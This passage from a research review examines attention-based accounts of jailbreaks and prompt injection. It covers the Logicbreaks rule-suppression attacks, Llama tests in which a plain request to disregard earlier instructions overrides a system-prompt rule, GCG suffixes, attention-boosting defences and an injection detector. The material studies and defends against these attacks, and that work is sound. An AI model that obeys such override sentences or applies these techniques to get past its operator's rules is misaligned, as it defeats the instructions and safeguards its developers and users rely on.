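How much the probing result adds depends on which token is the last one. Xue and colleagues write that the probes predict the final state "after chain-of-thought reasoning halts", which could mean that they read the vector at the end of the finished answer. By then, the model has already listed the items, so a probe might only be detecting what is in the text. In an attacked answer, it would find the attacker's items instead. If the vector comes from the end of the prompt, the result is more interesting, because the model would have computed the items before writing them. Even then, a probe that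 can separate true propositions from false ones does not show that the model stores them as anything close to zeros and ones, or that it uses them to reason.

Removing information from a model is a better test of whether the model uses it. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports such an experiment on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. Replacing the activity along one or two directions in a middle layer with its average value reduced accuracy on three sets of syllogisms from at least 97% to about 50%, which is chance. Performance on factual knowledge and arithmetic did not change. This is causal evidence that the models use a small part of their internal space for some logical tasks. It doesn't confirm the encoding in *Logicbreaks*, since syllogisms are much simpler than a chain of recipes. On PrOntoQA, a test of multi-step deduction, performance fell both when the researchers removed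 those directions and when they kept only those.

### Sweet potatoes, cats and snow

Xue and colleagues lacked the computing power to fine-tune the Llama models, so they tested Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 15 handwritten prompts, five questions for each of three rules. One is the sweet potato rule with its fixed reply, and the other two block questions about cats and snow in a similar way. Each system prompt also allows a related topic, such as oranges or dogs. They chose harmless subjects to keep the effects of safety training out of the results.

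On Llama, GCG found a working suffix for only one of the five examples Xue and colleagues tried. A plain English sentence asking the model to disregard its earlier instructions and answer the question worked on all 15 examples. The Llama results therefore concern one handwritten sentence, and almost all the evidence about automatically generated suffixes comes from GPT-2.

With that sentence added, attention to the suppressed rule fell in all 32 layers of Llama 3 and in 31 of the 32 layers of Llama 2. In layer 16 of Llama 3, it dropped from 0.98 to 0.44. The problem with the GPT-2 measurement is even worse here. A model that follows the sweet potato rule has to copy a sentence from it, which would naturally involve strong attention to the rule, while a model that answers the question has nothing to copy. Xue and colleagues describe the connection between their theory and large language models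 as "only correlational" and warn against drawing definitive conclusions about large models from it.

Unlike the attacks in the theory, the handwritten sentence also has a clear meaning. It tells the model to drop a rule, which propositional Horn logic cannot express. A model that obeys may have understood both the rule and the request, and given priority to the later instruction. The logic correctly records that the model did not apply the rule, but it cannot represent a conflict between two instructions or determine which should take priority.

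## What later research did with the idea

Xue and colleagues presented *Logicbreaks* as a poster at ICLR 2025. The most direct follow-up, partly by the same team, examined the problem of conflicting instructions that the sweet potato experiment had raised. Other groups have studied how attention shifts during jailbreaks and similar attacks, and still others have looked for the cause in safety training.

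Attention suppression was the main rule suppression attack in the first version of *Logicbreaks*, but it has a separate theorem in the last. However, the rule suppression measurements on GPT-2 and Llama are all of attention, so they are mostly relevant to that theorem. Xue and colleagues write in the final abstract that popular attack algorithms induce attention patterns "that align with our theory". They are more careful in the introduction, where they call the framework a "preliminary working theory".

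### Instructions in competition

The follow-up is *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), by Vitoria Guardieiro, Avishree Khare, Adam Stein and Eric Wong. Khare and Wong also co-wrote *Logicbreaks*. The new paper keeps the one-layer reasoner but sorts its rows into two groups. The first group contains instruction rules, which come from the system prompt or another instruction that should hold. The second contains all the rows that compete with them, including the user's text and the proof states the reasoner has already produced.

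Guardieiro and colleagues add a constant B to the attention score of every instruction row before softmax, which multiplies its weight by e^B relative to a competing row. Suppose that m instruction rows and k competing rows apply. Without the boost, every applicable row has a weight of about 1/(m + k). With it, an instruction row has e^B/(m·e^B + k) and a competing row only 1/(m·e^B + k). The weight of each competing row therefore shrinks by the inflation factor:

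(m·e^B + k) / (m + k)

With one instruction row, four competing rows and B = 2.5, e^B is about 12.2. The instruction row's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.75, and each competing row's weight falls from 0.20 to 0.06. The inflation factor is 16.2/5, or about 3.2, so an attacker's row has to be about three times as large to add the same amount to the state.

The factor can approach e^B when most applicable rows are instructions, but it is only 1.1 with one instruction row and 100 competing rows. Each reasoning step adds another proof state to the competing rows, so a fixed boost gives less protection as the output gets longer.

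The inflation factor is also an uneven guide to how much harder each attack becomes, as the crafting example shows. Let the four recipes be the instruction. Two of them apply at the first step, against three competing rows: the attack row and two copies of the known facts. With B = 2.5, the inflation factor is 5.5. The table gives the smallest strength κ at which each attack works, with μ = 10 as before and with κ restored to the rule suppression suffix:

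| Attack | κ without boost | κ with boost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the fishing rod without grounds | 0.33 | 1.82 | 5.5 |
| Forget the sheep | 2.33 | 3.82 | 1.6 |
| Suppress Log → Stick | 0.83 | 11.27 | 13.5 |

The factor is exact for the fishing rod because only the attack row affects its total. Rule suppression becomes much harder because the attacker has to cancel a conclusion the boost has enlarged. The sheep gains little protection because the two rows that assert it are competing rows, which the boost shrinks along with the attack. Guardieiro and colleagues prove a valid lower bound for fact amnesia, but they restate it as the required strength growing by at least the inflation factor, which does not hold here. If the boosted text also included the original list of starting items, the threshold for forgetting the sheep would rise to about 15.8.

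### The cost of too much boosting

Competing rows are often harmless, and many are necessary, including the user's question and any details the user supplies. For example, the user might add a recipe to the crafting example that turns a log into planks. Without a boost or an attack, four rows then apply at the first step, and the value for planks reaches 10/4 = 2.5. With B = 2.5, it reaches only 0.38, well short of the 2/3 needed to count as true. B would have to stay below about 1.9 for the planks to count as true.

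Guardieiro and colleagues prove that boosting preserves correct reasoning if each competing row keeps enough weight, which may require a larger μ. But a larger μ also strengthens the attacker's rows. Any setting that lets the planks recipe work also lets the bare false statement "I have Fishing Rod" take effect, because both rows have the same weight. The boost controls how much everything outside the instruction counts, whether it is useful or harmful.

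### Tests of the boost

Guardieiro and colleagues first tested the boost on the learned reasoner from *Logicbreaks*, using the same suffixes. As B increased, fact amnesia and rule suppression required more copies of the attack row. For state coercion, the boost slowed how quickly outputs for different inputs became alike, which was also the measure in the original experiments. On inputs without an attack, accuracy fell only from 99.6% at B = 0 to 99.3% at B = 2.5. These results support the theory's prediction of the effect's direction. However, the suffixes followed fixed formulas, so the test does not show how well the boost would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

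They then applied the method, which they call InstABoost, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It adds the same B to the scores of all instruction tokens, in every layer and attention head. They tuned its strength on separate validation examples and compared it with the plain instruction and with SpotLight, an earlier method that guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention. These are the average success rates for four groups of tasks:

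| Task | Instruction alone | InstABoost | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a power- or wealth-seeking persona | 0.860 | 0.925 | 0.790 |
| Express a given emotion | 0.693 | 0.880 | 0.927 |
| Answer factual questions | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.580 |
| Complete a sentence without toxic language | 0.640 | 0.620 | 0.580 |

Boosting produced a clear gain on emotions and a smaller one on personas, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. It did not improve results on factual questions, where an instruction to answer correctly cannot supply missing knowledge, or on toxicity, where the small drop is well within the margin of error. In the tasks labelled "Jailbreak", success means a harmful answer that overrides the model's refusal, so boosting can weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them.

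*Logicbreaks* left open whether attention to an instruction affects compliance or merely correlates with it. In these experiments, the researchers changed the attention weights directly and the model followed some instructions more often, which is causal evidence that attention matters. But the tasks in the table contain no adversarial suffix, and they mostly test whether the model uses an instructed style instead of its usual one. They don't show that boosting attention would restore the sweet potato rule after a user has told the model to ignore it.

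SpotLight shows the predicted drawback most clearly. When Guardieiro and colleagues asked the model to define art while sounding sad, a moderate setting produced a sad but relevant answer. At a stronger setting, the model expressed sadness but didn't define art, and the answer's relevance score fell from 2 to 0 on a scale of 0 to 2. According to the theory, this happens because SpotLight's adjustable boost keeps growing until the instruction has its guaranteed share, however little that leaves for the question. Even when InstABoost multiplied the instruction's weight by 19 before softmax rescaled the weights, its answer stayed relevant, though the fluency score fell from 2 to 1.

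### Attention in jailbreaks and injected instructions

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) give independent evidence that attention matters in suffix attacks. Their main text does not cite *Logicbreaks*. They studied suffixes produced by GCG, mainly on Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the last position before the answer. The suffixes contributed at least one and a half times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the contribution of the original request almost disappeared.

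When Ben-Tov and colleagues also blocked attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens just before the answer, otherwise successful attacks consistently failed. Blocking other routes had much less effect. They then tested a defence that reduces the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text to a tenth of their size, without having to identify the suffix. On a set of difficult attacks, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, to 16% on Qwen 2.5 and to 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two general tests of ability fell by at most about two percentage points.

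Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the suffix's influence before the model wrote anything. This avoids a weakness of the GPT-2 and Llama measurements in *Logicbreaks*, where lower attention to a rule could simply reflect the missing sentence in the answer. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have more influence, and this held when they looked only at attempts the model refused.

The match with *Logicbreaks* is still only partial. These attacks reduce the influence of the user's harmful request, whereas Xue and colleagues measured attention to a rule in the prompt. The prompts here contain no such rule, because the refusal comes from training. In the terms of *Logicbreaks*, the effect may be closer to fact amnesia than to rule suppression. The model would still have its learned rule against harmful requests but would lose track of the fact that this request is harmful. Ben-Tov and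 colleagues do not test this interpretation.

Prompt injection is closer to the setting of *Logicbreaks*, because the original instruction is in the prompt. In these attacks, a document or web page that the model is processing contains its own instructions. *Attention Tracker* (2024), by Kuo-Han Hung and colleagues, reports that attention from the last input token shifts away from the original instruction and towards the injected one. They call this the distraction effect and found it was stronger when attacks succeeded.

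Their detector uses this shift as a warning sign. It identifies the relevant attention heads once, on synthetic data, then checks each new input in a single pass without further training. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests whether the same heads and warning threshold still work on new kinds of data in a realistic agent setting. It also proposes replacing the single threshold with a linear classifier.

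A detector can work even if the shift in attention doesn't cause the failure, because a model that follows the injected instruction for some other reason would presumably attend to it too. The distraction effect therefore fits the theory of competing rules, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments in which researchers changed attention directly.

### Safety training as a rival explanation

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt offered a different account of jailbreaks in 2023, a year before *Logicbreaks*. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) summarises their account as saying that jailbreaks succeed because of competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Objectives compete when a prompt makes the model's safety training conflict with its training to follow instructions. Generalization is mismatched when a model can understand a request in an unusual form,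 but its safety training did not prepare it to refuse requests in that form.

This account and *Logicbreaks* mostly answer different questions, and they concern different rules. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt treat the model as a black box and ask why training leaves it open to jailbreaks that break the rules it learned. *Logicbreaks* starts with a reasoner that perfectly follows the rules in its prompt and examines what calculation makes it stop. Both accounts could be correct, since an attacker could exploit a gap in a model's safety training by shifting the model's attention.

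The idea of competing objectives is close to the work of Guardieiro and colleagues, where instruction rules and other rules compete for weight. It also offers a natural explanation for the sweet potato result. A chat model learns in training to follow both the developer's instructions and the user's, so a request to ignore the system prompt puts two learned behaviors in conflict. This explains why a plain English sentence works, which the vectors in *Logicbreaks* do not explain.

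Mismatched generalization has no such counterpart, because the reasoner in *Logicbreaks* always receives the correct starting facts. He et al. found signs that real models can get those facts wrong. They tested seven jailbreak methods on five language models, using classifiers trained to tell safe requests from harmful ones by the models' internal vectors. Jailbreaks moved the vectors of harmful requests towards the region classified as safe. They also strengthened the model components that promote agreement and weakened those that promote refusal, and the two changes were strongly correlated.

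The two accounts would conflict if either were meant to explain every jailbreak, and they suggest different remedies. Boosting attention to a rule may help when the model detects that the rule applies but gives it too little weight. It would probably do little for a model that classifies a harmful request as safe, because the rule's condition would never be met. That model needs better training in detecting harmful requests.
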